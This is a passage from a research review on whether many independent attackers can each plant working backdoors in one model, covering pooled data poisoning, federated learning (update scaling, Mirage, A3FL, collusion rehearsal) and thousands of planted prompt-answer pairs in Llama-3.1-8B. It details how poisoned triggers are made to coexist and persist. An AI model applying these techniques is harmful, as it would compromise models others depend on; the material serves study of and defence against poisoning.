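Other results fit the guessing explanation less well. Five attackers with different labels should average 20%, but they averaged 14.6%, 6.6% and 31.3% at the three densities. The explanation also assumes that the network draws labels at random, but a classifier outputs the label with the highest score. In the game where 40 of 100 attackers wanted "deer" and no other label had more than 20, a network that could detect only noise should always have output "deer". The average would have been 40%, but it was 30.8%. Perhaps the network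 could partly distinguish the triggers.

The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from the most detailed games of 2021. Every attacker in those games wanted the same label, so all of them would have succeeded against a network that recognised only noise. Instead, average success on CIFAR-10 fell to 47% with two attackers, 29% with three and 13% with four. On MNIST it fell to 53%, 27% and 10%.

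### Conflicting labels

Choosing different target labels does little harm to the attacks when the triggers are easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues chose targets at random for ten attackers, so any two had a 90% chance of wanting different labels. Excluding BadNets and Adv, the triggers still averaged a 96% success rate. In the experiments by Alex and colleagues, all seven attackers wanted different labels, and most of their backdoors worked.

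Sorting the results by both similarity and label brings most of them into line.

| | Same label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Different kinds of trigger** | Ten triggers averaged 98.5% | Eight of ten triggers averaged 96%, and seven in another network averaged 81% |
| **Similar triggers** | BadNets and Adv reached almost 100%, and five random-pixel triggers averaged 94% in 2022 but 13% in 2021 | BadNets and Adv averaged 52% and 42%, and five random-pixel triggers averaged 7% in 2022 |

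Only the 13% figure clearly doesn't fit. Battiloro and colleagues derived bounds with the same structure for groups who alter their data. In those bounds, a rival reduces a group's guarantee only if it uses an overlapping signal and wants a different label.

Datta and Shadbolt considered the same combinations in their appendix, two years before either coexistence study. They reasoned that attackers with similar triggers and the same label should act like a single attacker, while attackers with similar triggers but different labels should conflict. If the triggers were far apart, they expected success to depend mostly on whether the network had enough capacity to store a separate backdoor for each.

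Datta and Shadbolt then rejected the last prediction because of two experiments. Larger networks had not helped the attackers, and attacks with deliberately dissimilar triggers had also failed. They concluded that triggers collide inside the network even when far apart by cosine distance. But those dissimilar triggers were probably too faint to work even for a lone attacker. The later experiments, which used different kinds of trigger that mostly worked alone, gave the result that Datta and Shadbolt had originally predicted.

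### Training and testing

The studies also trained their networks differently. Datta and Shadbolt used a learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, of 0.001 and stopped after about 30 passes through the data. Li and colleagues started their ResNet-18 at a rate of 0.1, lowered it to 0.01 at the 40th pass and stopped at the 60th. Longer training at higher rates may have let the network learn finer differences between triggers. A lone attacker did well under Datta and Shadbolt's settings, so if the difference in training explains the disagreement, it must be because telling triggers apart takes longer than learning one.

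The 2021 study is harder to explain this way. Its networks trained for 50 passes in batches of 32 images, a quarter of the size Li and colleagues used, so they took more steps on a dataset of similar size.

Two other differences should have favoured the Oxford attackers. Li and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped their training images. This moves a trigger's pixels, which should make a pattern that depends on exact positions harder to learn. The Oxford papers mention no such step in their undefended games. The Oxford tests also had a 10% baseline, while Alex and colleagues' was close to zero.

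The suspected mix-up of triggers and labels in the 2022 tests could explain more of the disagreement. The program generated each attacker's trigger from the attacker's position in a list, so a different list order in training and testing would have mixed them up. But there is no direct evidence that this happened, and it wouldn't explain the 2021 games, where swapping triggers between attackers who share a label should make no difference.

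### The two theorems

Datta and Shadbolt offer two theorems to explain why backdoors fail in a crowd. The first concerns an image that contains a trigger, in a problem with K possible labels. They claim that as the number of attackers N grows without limit,

probability that the model outputs any given label → 1 / K.

Their proof has three main steps:

1. They split the model's error on a poisoned image into one part due to the picture and another due to the trigger.
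2. They argue that adding a random trigger to an image produces a random result, and that with infinitely many attackers the triggers follow a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely.
3. They conclude that the model's response to a trigger must also be uniform.

The first step relies on a toy model whose output is its weights multiplied by its input, and whose error is the output minus the correct label. Training this model would never finish, because a more negative output always gives a lower error. Real image classifiers aren't built this way, and their errors don't generally split into separate parts for the picture and the trigger.

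The second step is wrong because a random variable need not be uniform. A loaded die is random, but some of its faces come up more often than others. Datta and Shadbolt's lemma shows only that the altered image is a random variable, not how likely each value is.

The more basic problem with the last step is that each attacker uses one trigger and always pairs it with the same label. The labels may look random across attackers, but a model that can tell the triggers apart can learn which label goes with each, however many attackers there are. The theorem would need to assume that the model can't distinguish the triggers, and Datta and Shadbolt neither state nor prove this.

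The theorem is false in general. If every attacker wants "deer", they all succeed when the model classifies every noisy image as deer, however many attackers there are. Datta and Shadbolt tested this case with 100 attackers and measured an average success of 99.8%, although the theorem's limit is 10%. Even where the limit is right, the theorem doesn't show how quickly success approaches it as attackers are added, so it can't explain failures with five attackers.

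The second theorem is about how much a network can store. Let θ be the network's current weights, and let φ be a change to the weights that would store one or more backdoors. C is the network's total error on clean data, and Pᵢ is its total error on attacker i's poison. Training accepts the change only if

C(θ + φ) + P₁(θ + φ) + … + Pₙ(θ + φ) < C(θ) + P₁(θ) + … + Pₙ(θ),

where n is the number of attackers. In other words, the change must reduce errors on poison by more than it increases errors on clean data. Datta and Shadbolt argue that a network of fixed size has room for only a limited number of such changes, and that training prefers those that help several attackers at once. They conclude that the network stores far fewer backdoors than there are attackers.

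The inequality doesn't limit the number of backdoors. Clean images don't contain the triggers, so a well-targeted backdoor barely affects the network's errors on them, and each extra backdoor reduces the errors on another attacker's poison. The limit has to come from the size of the network. Datta and Shadbolt cite an earlier finding that a backdoor could fit in 0.05% of a network's capacity. At that rate, 100 backdoors would take up 5%, even if they shared no capacity. Li and colleagues' ten backdoors worked in a ResNet-18, the same type of network that failed to learn five in the 2022 games.

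Their rule for choosing between changes also differs from real training, because it counts how many attackers' errors a change would reduce and ignores the size of each reduction. In ordinary training, large errors usually have more influence than small ones. If the network keeps getting one attacker's images badly wrong, training keeps adjusting it to learn that attacker's trigger.

Datta and Shadbolt describe the conclusion that only a few backdoors fit as "empirically demonstrated", so the theorem depends on the experiments it is supposed to explain.

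A supporting lemma can be checked directly. It gives the amount of poison that an attacker would need to get a backdoor accepted through quantity alone. If r is the fraction of the image that the trigger covers, B is the amount of poisoned data and R is the rest of the training set, the condition is

(2r − 1) × B > R.

Datta and Shadbolt set r to one half and conclude that B must be more than twice R. But when r is one half, the left side is zero, so no amount of poison would be enough. Their conclusion is correct only for a trigger that covers three-quarters of the image. Even with a trigger that covers the whole image, an attacker would have to poison more than half of the training set, yet a lone attacker in the same paper succeeded by poisoning 0.44%. The lemma is wrong because it assumes that a backdoor does as much harm on each clean image as it does good on each poisoned one.

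Li and colleagues suggest three mechanisms for how triggers interact, and describe the theory as underexplored:

- Conspicuous triggers such as BadNets and Dynamic may dominate training and overwrite subtler ones such as Nash and WaNet.
- Similar triggers may rely on the same internal features, so that they interfere with or activate one another.
- Traces of an old backdoor may remain in the weights and return when a related trigger arrives.

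Their own results count against the first mechanism when the attackers poison the data simultaneously. With random targets and a 1% share each, BadNets succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 96% for Nash and 97% for WaNet. The second mechanism fits the conflict between BadNets and Adv. The third applies only to attackers who arrive one after another, so it is irrelevant to the Oxford games.

### The missing control

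To measure interference directly, an experimenter would train one network on data poisoned by a single attacker and another on data poisoned by that attacker and its rivals. The attacker's trigger, label and number of poisoned images would be the same in both training sets. In the first set, clean images would replace the rivals' poisoned images, so that both sets were the same size.

Alex and colleagues came closest to this, because they kept each attack's number of poisoned images the same whether they ran it alone or with the others. But their triggers were all of different kinds and had different labels, and coexistence is easiest to explain when both differ.

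Li and colleagues used more poison per trigger when they tested triggers alone than when they tested them together, and they made this comparison only for triggers with the same target.

In the 2021 study, attackers apparently also had more poison when they acted alone than when they acted alongside others. Datta and colleagues write that they generated "working trigger patterns", which may mean that they discarded triggers that failed alone. If so, some of the solo scores were partly luck, and average success would have dropped a little on retraining even without rivals. That drop is unlikely to account for much of the 47-point fall.

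Datta and Shadbolt use fixed budgets, which provide roughly the right comparison for random-pixel triggers if the appendix describes those budgets correctly. But they compare a lone attacker with the average of 100 others, and don't report how each of those others would have done alone. They also don't explain what replaced the missing attackers' data in the smaller games.

The groups whose backdoors coexisted don't seem to have been trying to resolve this disagreement. Alex and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had evaluated several backdoor attacks at once, and they cite neither Oxford study. Li and colleagues compare their work with five earlier studies of multiple triggers, but not with either Oxford study. Neither group tested a set of random-pixel triggers like the ones that had failed.

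Both groups have released their code, so this experiment would be fairly easy to run. Someone could put two random-pixel triggers, each with a 6% share, into Li and colleagues' training set-up, then train networks with each trigger alone, with both triggers sharing a label, and with both triggers using different labels. These runs, each repeated several times, would supply the missing S(6%, 0). If similarity is the problem, the pair should do well with a shared label and badly with different ones. If both versions work, the Oxford failures more likely come from how those networks were trained or tested.

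## How many separately planted triggers can one model hold?

One image classifier can hold at least 2,000 random triggers, each with its own target label, so the Oxford attackers probably didn't fail because their networks ran out of capacity. In most experiments with very large numbers of triggers, a single party planted them all and could avoid clashes. But hundreds of people who chose their triggers independently have also planted working triggers in the same model.

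### Do larger networks hold more backdoors?

According to the second Oxford theorem, a network's size limits how many backdoors it can store. If so, larger networks should hold more. Datta and Shadbolt tested this with ten networks, ranging from one with 15,722 weights to a VGG-11 with 128.8 million, about 8,000 times as many.

With five attackers, the mean ASR was below 40% whatever the size of the network. Datta and Shadbolt reasonably conclude that the backfiring effect does not depend on capacity. They also take their experiments as evidence that networks store few backdoors, but if a shortage of room had caused the failures, millions of extra weights should have helped. Triggers that are hard to tell apart, training that stops too early or a mistake in the tests would lower the measured ASR in large and small networks alike.

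The test can't show how many backdoors each network could have held without that obstacle. A lone attacker also did somewhat worse in the larger networks, so the networks differed in how easily they learned even a single trigger.

A rough calculation suggests that even the smallest network had room for more than five backdoors. It takes about 34 bits to specify four pixels in a 784-pixel image and just over three to specify one of ten labels, or about 37 bits per backdoor. If each weight stored only one bit, 15,722 weights could hold about 420 backdoors. Training may not produce an encoding this compact, and the network also needs its weights to recognise pictures, but five attackers should not come close to using up its capacity.

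### Users who each plant their own backdoor

The best evidence about independent attackers comes from a method that lets honest users check whether a company has removed their data from a model. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020), each user plants a backdoor in their own data before handing it over. If the trigger still works after the company says it has deleted the data, the model probably still depends on that data.

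Users choose their triggers and target labels at random, without consulting one another. On most of the image datasets, a trigger sets four random pixels to a fixed value. On AG News, a news dataset, it replaces four of the last 15 words with words the user picks. In the main experiments, 5% of users each poison half of their data. The numbers of users and examples below follow from the paper's description of how the data was divided.

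| Dataset | Users planting a trigger | Poisoned examples per user | Mean ASR | Clean accuracy without and with the triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (digits) | 40 | 112 | 95.6% | 99.0%, 98.9% |
| FEMNIST (digits, grouped by writer) | About 135 | About 45 | 99.98% | 99.5%, 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 48 | 95.7% | 91.0%, 90.5% |
| ImageNet | 25 | About 1,300 | 93.9% | 76.1%, 75.5% |
| AG News | About 23 | About 380 | 95.6% | 91.6%, 91.4% |

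Triggers that nobody had planted worked about as often as chance would predict, so the high scores really do come from the backdoors.

On CIFAR-10, each user poisoned about 0.13% of the training set, less than a third of the share each of 100 Oxford attackers had in 2022. The network, a ResNet-20, had about 270,000 weights, compared with 11 million in the Oxford studies' ResNet-18. Twenty users still averaged 95.7%, while five Oxford attackers with different labels averaged between 6.6% and 31.3%.

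Sommer and colleagues then increased participation until every user was planting a trigger, which by the same calculation gives 400 triggers on CIFAR-10, 800 on EMNIST and about 2,700 on FEMNIST. Half of each training set was now poison, but they report that the method still worked and that clean accuracy barely changed. Each user had a fixed budget. They did not run a single user for comparison, but the averages at 5% participation were too high for interference to have reduced them much.

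These results weaken one explanation for the Oxford failures, that networks can't separate triggers of the same kind. Every CIFAR-10 trigger here was a handful of bright dots that differed from the others only in position, and most pairs of users wanted different labels. The network still learned the triggers, even though training shifted and flipped the images. But two differences between the experiments could have contributed to the Oxford failures. The Oxford triggers were much denser, so any two overlapped far more, and training in the 2022 Oxford study lasted about 30 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the ResNet-20.

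The method requires at least a few tens of examples per user, and later training can overwrite a working backdoor. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) criticises such checks because they become useless if the planted changes lose their effect.

### One trigger for every class

A single attacker might want to be able to force a model to give any label they choose. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) did this on ImageNet by planting a separate trigger for each of its 1,000 classes, and compared two ways of choosing the triggers.

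The simpler method gives each class a grid of 30 randomly coloured squares, always in the same corner and covering 3.8% of the picture. The other method gives similar classes similar triggers, so a poisoned image for one class also helps the network learn the triggers for others. The attacker runs sample images through an existing classifier and reduces its internal representation of each class to 30 numbers. Each number becomes a 1 if it is above the average for all classes and a 0 otherwise, and the attacker draws the resulting code as a black-and-white grid.

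The table gives the ASR averaged over all classes. The 1,000-class networks were ResNet-18s and the rest were ResNet-101s.

| Classes, each with its own trigger | Poisoned images per class | Random triggers | Coordinated triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 80.1% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.1% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 99.98% | 99.73% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.03% | 91.75% |
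| 6,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 47.31% |

The random triggers are closer to what selfish attackers would plant, although a single party gave each trigger a different label and the same number of images. With eight images per trigger, all 1,000 triggers worked in a ResNet-18, the network used in the Oxford games. Clean accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 68.5% for a network trained without poison.

Random triggers failed with 4,000 classes, but each class had only three images. They also failed with 1,000 classes when each had two or five images, so having too few images per class is a more likely cause than the model's limited capacity. Giving each of the 4,000 classes eight images would test this, but Schneider and colleagues kept the total at 12,000 images for all the larger datasets.

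Coordination makes the most difference when poison is scarce. In one experiment, Schneider and colleagues gave 100 classes a single poisoned image each and varied the amount for the other 900. With coordinated triggers, the ASR for the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70% as the others received more poison. Random triggers showed no such gain. However, the coordinated triggers stayed below 100% ASR even with eight images per class, because 30 bits were too few to give every class a distinct code.

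The type of trigger mattered too. When Schneider and colleagues blended the random grids faintly over the whole picture, the ASR stayed at 0.1% even with eight images per class, while coordinated triggers reached 92.9%. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed coordinated triggers that people can't see. They report an ASR of up to 91.3% across the same 1,000 classes, poisoning as little as 0.16% of the training set.

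Schneider and colleagues also found that their network learned the random patches only after about 70 passes through the training data, when it had begun to overfit, or memorise individual training images. That fits the suggestion that the 2022 Oxford networks were not trained for long enough. But each Oxford attacker had hundreds of images, which should have made the triggers much quicker to learn.

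### Owners who mark their own photographs

Many people can also leave weaker traces in one model. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for people to detect whether somebody has trained a model on their photographs. An owner blends a faint second picture, called a mark, into some of their photographs before posting them, but does not control the labels. If a model trains on these photographs, adding the mark to a new image should slightly raise the model's probability for the label attached to them, perhaps from 1% to 10%. The owner checks for this shift with a statistical test on many images.

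Wenger and colleagues marked 10% of the photographs in each affected class, using a different mark for each class. On FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 people, they marked up to half of the classes, or about 265. Their test detected the marks in every trial at that level, and in at least 85% of trials when fewer classes had marks. It told one planted mark from another in about 70% of comparisons. On ImageNet, with 100 marked classes, it detected 96% of marks and gave false alarms 2% of the time. In the experiments on smaller datasets, including FaceScrub, the models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

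Several owners could even mark the same class. The test found all six marks in one CIFAR-100 class when each was on 5% of the class's images. Two marks with different labels remained distinguishable when up to 60% of one came from the other.

These show that a model can retain hundreds of separate associations, but they are not working backdoors, because a small shift in probability usually leaves the model's answer unchanged. An attacker needs a much stronger association to change it.

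Marks did fail when every training image contained similar patterns. Wenger and colleagues simulated a company that blends extra pictures into its training images to hide the owners' marks. At 20% opacity, the extra pictures reduced the detection rate to zero, but the model also lost at least 5% of its accuracy. The researchers think the original marks were no longer unusual enough for the model to learn. Many attackers using similar triggers might have the same effect.

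### Thousands of secret prompts in a language model

The largest count comes from efforts to recognise stolen copies of language models. The owner trains the model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, then sends that prompt to a service suspected of running a copy. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 of these prompt-answer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, with little loss of general ability. Each prompt was 16 tokens long, and each answer was one token (a word or part of a word).

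The choice of answers made this possible. With ordinary English prompts and random answers, the model's benchmark scores dropped sharply after 256 pairs. Nasery and colleagues instead chose answers that were plausible but unlikely under the original model. They excluded the most probable tokens, which together had 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three. The chosen answers had an average probability of 1.4% under the original model. To limit the damage further, they mixed in text generated by the original model and repeatedly pulled the weights back towards their original values.

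They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions to see how many pairs it would remember. Of 1,024 pairs, 77% survived, compared with 8.9% when the answers were random. Of 8,192 pairs, over 60% survived, or more than 4,900. The proportion falls as the owner adds pairs, but the total number that survive grows.

Model size made little difference. A one-billion-parameter version still kept about half of its 8,192 pairs, and with 1,024 pairs the smaller models kept more than the larger ones.

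However, storing a pair is easier than learning a backdoor. The model only has to recognise one exact sentence, whereas a trigger has to work on inputs the model has never seen. The owner also controls the training and picks answers that fit the model's existing tendencies. An attacker who wants a particular harmful output can't choose outputs this way, so the random answers are a closer comparison. With random answers, the model's general ability declined long before the number of pairs reached the thousands.

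### How often would independent triggers clash?

These results imply that selfish attackers could probably fit a few hundred backdoors in even a small image classifier, provided each attacker had a few dozen examples and the triggers were distinct. Attackers who choose their triggers independently can't guarantee that the triggers will be distinct.

Sommer and colleagues estimated how many distinct triggers are available on EMNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. There are about 15.6 billion ways to choose four of them. They suggest that two triggers interfere if they share three pixels, and the chance that two random triggers share at least three is

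(4 × 780 + 1) / 15.6 billion ≈ 0.0000002.

In the experiment where everyone took part, 800 users had planted triggers and another 200 had triggers that the network had never seen. A few of those 200 found that their triggers worked, even though the expected number of clashes across the 160,000 pairs between the two groups was only 0.03. Sommer and colleagues attribute this to cross-activation between similar triggers with the same target label.

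Networks must therefore confuse triggers that are less alike than the estimate assumes. If sharing two pixels is enough, networks would confuse about 19 of the 160,000 pairs, and about two of those would also share a label, which is closer to what happened. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such confusion. Training on poisoned data makes a whole region of the model's internal representations lead to the attacker's label, and many patterns besides the original trigger can reach that region.

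Under the two-pixel rule, one party could choose 51,156 triggers for EMNIST without a clash. If about 110 attackers each chose a trigger independently, there would be an even chance of at least one clash, because the number of pairs that could clash grows much faster than the number of attackers.

But a clash would affect only the attackers involved. With 800 attackers, each would have about a 9% chance of sharing two trigger pixels with another. Even then, the network would train on both triggers and could learn to separate them by their other pixels. An attacker could also plant several triggers in case one failed. Chance overlaps between sparse triggers might therefore ruin a few attacks, but they can't explain games where most attackers failed.

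## What changes when contributors send model updates instead of data?

In the experiments described so far, one party collected everybody's data and trained the model on it. In federated learning, contributors keep their data, train copies of a shared model and send back only the changes. Attackers then often contribute at different times, which makes it easier for one backdoor to overwrite another. When three independent attackers wanted different labels, the usual attack methods typically left only one of the three backdoors working. Attackers who contribute in every round can mostly avoid this, and attackers who share a trigger and a label strengthen each other's backdoor.

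### How federated learning works

Hospitals or banks might use federated learning to train a model together without showing anyone their records. Each participant is called a client, and a central server coordinates the training in rounds:

1. The server picks some clients at random, often 10 out of 100, and sends them the current global model.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data, usually for a few passes.
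3. Each client sends back an update, which is the difference between its trained weights and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model.

The server repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds, with a new random selection each time. If G is the global model's weights, Wᵢ the weights client i has after training, and n the number of clients in the round, then

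new G = G + (η / n) × [(W₁ − G) + … + (Wₙ − G)],

where η, the server's learning rate, controls how far the global model moves. Some servers also give more weight to clients with more data.

An attacker can still poison its own data, but it now also runs part of the training. It can train longer on the poisoned data or scale up its update before sending it. With ten clients and η = 0.1, one update moves the global model only a hundredth of the way towards that client's copy. An attacker who multiplies its update by 100 cancels this reduction and roughly replaces the global model with its own.

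The bigger change for competition between attackers is the timing of their updates. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, each attacker joins about a tenth of the rounds, and any two attackers both join fewer than 1% of them. Between an attacker's rounds, honest clients train on clean data and its backdoor fades. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports that a lone attacker's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.5% when it stopped to 17.2% after another 100 rounds with only honest clients.

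Datta and colleagues knew of earlier work on backdoors in federated learning but chose a simpler setting for their 2021 games.

### Eight attackers who join every round

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave up to eight clients their own triggers and target labels in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. Each trigger was a 24-pixel rectangle in the top-left corner, with shapes ranging from a single row to a single column. The attackers began after the model had learned its normal task, then joined every round without scaling up their updates. The table gives their average attack success rate (ASR).

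| Attackers | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 61.3% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 84.4% | 90.0% | 64.8% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 83.9% | 91.1% | 63.8% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 20.4% |
| 6 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 79.7% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 76.8% | 0.02% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a federated model can learn the separate backdoors without harming its performance on the main task. This fairly describes the results on three of the four datasets, but not on Tiny-ImageNet.

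The average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose with the number of attackers because most of those who joined later had triggers that worked better. The paper also interprets this rise as a sign that more attackers make the model more vulnerable, but each row of its table averages over a different set of triggers. The attacker present in every CIFAR-10 game had a success rate of 61.3% alone, 32.0% with two rivals and 55.9% with seven.

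A fairer comparison uses another of the paper's experiments, which tested each of the eight triggers alone. The solo averages were 99.4% on Fashion-MNIST, 97.2% on MNIST and 85.9% on CIFAR-10, so competing with seven other attackers lowered the average by between 9 and 15 points. The CIFAR-10 figure is uncertain because the table lists a lone attacker at 61.3%, while no trigger scored below 74% in these solo runs.

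Much of the loss fell on the attacker whose trigger was a single column of pixels. With seven rivals, its ASR was 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST, 49.3% on MNIST and 27.2% on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a vertical line is hard for the model to detect. But the triggers averaged 99.4% on Fashion-MNIST when used alone, which is possible only if each scored at least 95%, so the column worked well without rivals.

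Other triggers overlapped much more and still did well. The 4 × 6 and 6 × 4 rectangles have 24 pixels each, share 16 of them, and had different labels, yet they reached 86.8% and 90.0% on CIFAR-10. Sharing pixels is therefore not enough on its own to make a network confuse two triggers.

On Tiny-ImageNet, three attackers had attack success rates of 89.9%, 4.5% and 1.9%, and with eight attackers every backdoor failed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small for so many tasks. That seems unlikely, since Schneider and colleagues planted 1,000 working triggers in a ResNet-18, the same network used in this experiment. The attackers may instead have disrupted training, as clean accuracy fell from 51.5% with one attacker to 38.3% with eight. If all eight were among the ten clients in each round, 80% of the updates were malicious.

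Nguyen and colleagues also tried much briefer attacks. Each attacker joined for a single round, ten rounds after the previous attacker, and multiplied its update by 100. Each new backdoor worked almost every time at first, but ordinary training had reduced its ASR to close to zero by the time the next attacker joined. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the average ASR was 27.8% on Fashion-MNIST and below 4% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the last attacker's ASR was still 99.3%, but clean accuracy was 0.5%, which is what a model would get by giving every image the same label.

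In a third version, the attackers joined for 100 rounds and multiplied their updates by 100 divided by the number of attackers. Their average attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% on both Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 9.0%, and clean accuracy fell to 19.7%. Truly independent attackers could not choose this multiplier, because they would not know how many others there were.

### Attackers who wait to be picked

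Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, tested three attackers who knew nothing about one another. Their target labels were 0, 1 and 2, and each attacker blended a trigger into 12.5% of its own images. They could attack only between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and only when the server randomly selected them, so each would have had about ten chances.

The table gives the average ASR with no defence, and then the gap in percentage points between the best and worst attacker. All three attackers used the same method in each game.

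| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoning | 31.9%, gap 87.7 | 32.6%, gap 94.3 | 33.3%, gap 98.2 |
| PGD, which limits the size of the update | 31.3%, gap 92.8 | 32.3%, gap 93.9 | 33.1%, gap 98.8 |
| Neurotoxin, which uses weights that honest clients rarely change | 53.0%, gap 90.3 | 32.6%, gap 97.1 | 38.4%, gap 95.8 |
| Chameleon, which aligns poisoned and clean images inside the model | 39.7%, gap 80.0 | 24.1%, gap 27.5 | 45.6%, gap 87.1 |
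| A3FL, which optimises the trigger to survive attempts to unlearn it | 99.5%, gap 0.2 | 98.7%, gap 2.5 | 99.6%, gap 0.5 |
| Mirage, the paper's new method | 99.5%, gap 0.3 | 99.1%, gap 0.8 | 99.7%, gap 0.5 |

An average near 33% with a gap near 90 points means one attacker succeeded and two failed. For plain poisoning on GTSRB, the best attacker must have scored over 98% and the others less than 2%.

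The backdoor that works can change during training. In one of the paper's examples, two backdoors work alternately, probably because the attacker who sent the most recent update has the advantage. With three attackers, an average of two rival updates arrive between one attacker's consecutive updates. If only the latest backdoor works, the average attack success rate of N attackers is 1/N, or 33% for three.

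Attackers can conflict even when they use different methods. The supplement to *Infighting in the Dark* describes a game in which one attacker used plain poisoning, another Chameleon and another Neurotoxin, and they interfered with one another. *SPA* (2025) also tested three attackers, with labels 0, 1 and 2. Plain attacks interfered with one another, while A3FL's optimised triggers planted all three backdoors.

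These games don't show whether rivals destroyed the backdoors or the backdoors would have faded anyway. Neither does the experiment in which ten attackers poisoned one model in sequence, because it had no run with clean training alone. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, included that comparison for two backdoors. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 to link a slight warping of the image to one label, and then to link a pixel pattern to another. The first backdoor's ASR fell steadily as the network learned the second, and fell clearly less when they continued with ordinary training instead. So the second backdoor's poison weakened the first more than normal forgetting did, at least for this pair of triggers.

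A warp and a pixel pattern are very different triggers, and backdoors of both kinds worked in the same network when it trained on ten attackers' poisoned data at once. Using a different kind of trigger evidently protects a backdoor less when the attackers arrive one after another.

Timing could also explain why Nguyen and colleagues' eight attackers did so much better than these three. Their attackers joined every round, so each average included an update for every backdoor, much as pooled training mixes everyone's poison. Their triggers were also small rectangles instead of patterns blended into the picture, so timing may not be the whole explanation. Rerunning the eight-attacker game with random selection could test the effect of timing.

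### How Mirage avoids the conflict

Li, Zhao and colleagues trace the conflict to features, the network's internal representations of images. Clean images of birds have similar features, so they occupy one region of feature space, and clean images of trucks occupy another. Images with an ordinary trigger tend to fall outside all of these regions.

Two attackers who want different labels conflict if their triggered images fall in the same outside region. The attacker with more influence on the weights at that moment gets the label they want.

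Mirage avoids this by making triggered images look like genuine members of the target class inside the network. An attacker who wants "bird" aims for the bird region, and one who wants "truck" aims for the truck region. They don't need to agree on anything, provided they want different classes. Each time the server picks an attacker, it does the following:

1. It takes the feature-producing part of the current global model, leaves those weights fixed, and trains a small detector to tell genuine images of the target class from triggered ones.
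2. It adjusts the trigger to fool the detector, and the detector and trigger improve against each other.
3. It also adjusts the trigger to make each marked image less similar to its clean original, and to make the global model give it the target label. This moves the marked images away from the edge of the target region, so they stay inside it as the model changes.
4. It trains its copy of the model on images with the improved trigger and sends the update.

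In a longer experiment, the attackers stopped at round 2,100 and training continued to round 3,000. Mirage and A3FL still had average attack success rates above 90% after those 900 rounds, while the other methods' rates dropped quickly.

The supplement reports games with one to five attackers. The table gives the average ASR and, in brackets, the lowest and highest individual scores.

| Attackers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
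|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 99.2% (98.9–99.4) | 99.5% (99.3–99.7) | 99.6% (99.4–99.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (98.6–99.0) | 99.1% (98.7–99.5) | 99.7% (99.5–99.9) |
| 4 | 98.4% (97.5–98.9) | 99.3% (98.5–99.9) | 99.2% (97.3–100) |
| 5 | 98.5% (97.5–99.5) | 99.2% (98.7–99.8) | 99.6% (98.5–100) |

Each new attacker brought its own client and data, so the budget per attacker was fixed, and sharing a model barely reduced the attackers' success. A small 5 × 5 patch worked nearly as well as a blended pattern, with an average attack success rate (ASR) between 94.6% and 96.1%.

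Some of this success may not come from poisoning. An attacker who optimises a pattern against the current model can sometimes make it give the wrong label without altering its training. Li, Zhao and colleagues compare a more aggressive version of their trigger to such patterns. Testing the optimised triggers on an unpoisoned model would show how much of the attack success rate comes from a planted backdoor.

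All the attackers in the table used Mirage. The paper doesn't test one Mirage user against several plain attackers, and a selfish attacker can't choose its rivals' methods. Plain attackers could still change the weights that produce the features, although in principle they would have less reason to disturb the region for clean birds.

A3FL solves the conflict almost as well as Mirage because its triggers, though still outside the clean regions, end up in separate places. Mirage's main advantage over A3FL is against defences that look for images outside the clean regions.

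### One adversary with several targets

Independent attackers can't coordinate their triggers, but one adversary who controls several clients can plan for conflicts between triggers. *Act in Collusion* (Liu, Man and colleagues, 2024) studied an adversary with three clients, each with its own trigger and label. Each client attacked three times, in different rounds from the others, and scaled up its updates.

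Liu and colleagues' remedy is to have each client also train on the other clients' backdoors. In a batch of 64 images, 8 carry the client's own trigger, 3 carry each of the other two triggers, and 50 are clean. For comparison, they also ran the attack with 14 images carrying the client's own trigger and none carrying the others, which kept the number of poisoned images the same.

| Dataset | ASRs without rehearsal | ASRs with rehearsal | ASRs with rehearsal, 30 rounds after each attack |
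|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3%, 100.0%, 3.6% | 96.9%, 94.5%, 99.3% | 78.4%, 89.3%, 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0%, 100.0%, 0% | 91.2%, 95.8%, 92.3% | 69.1%, 88.0%, 58.7% |
| GTSRB | 0%, 100.0%, 0% | 98.7%, 99.8%, 99.3% | 96.8%, 99.7%, 99.3% |

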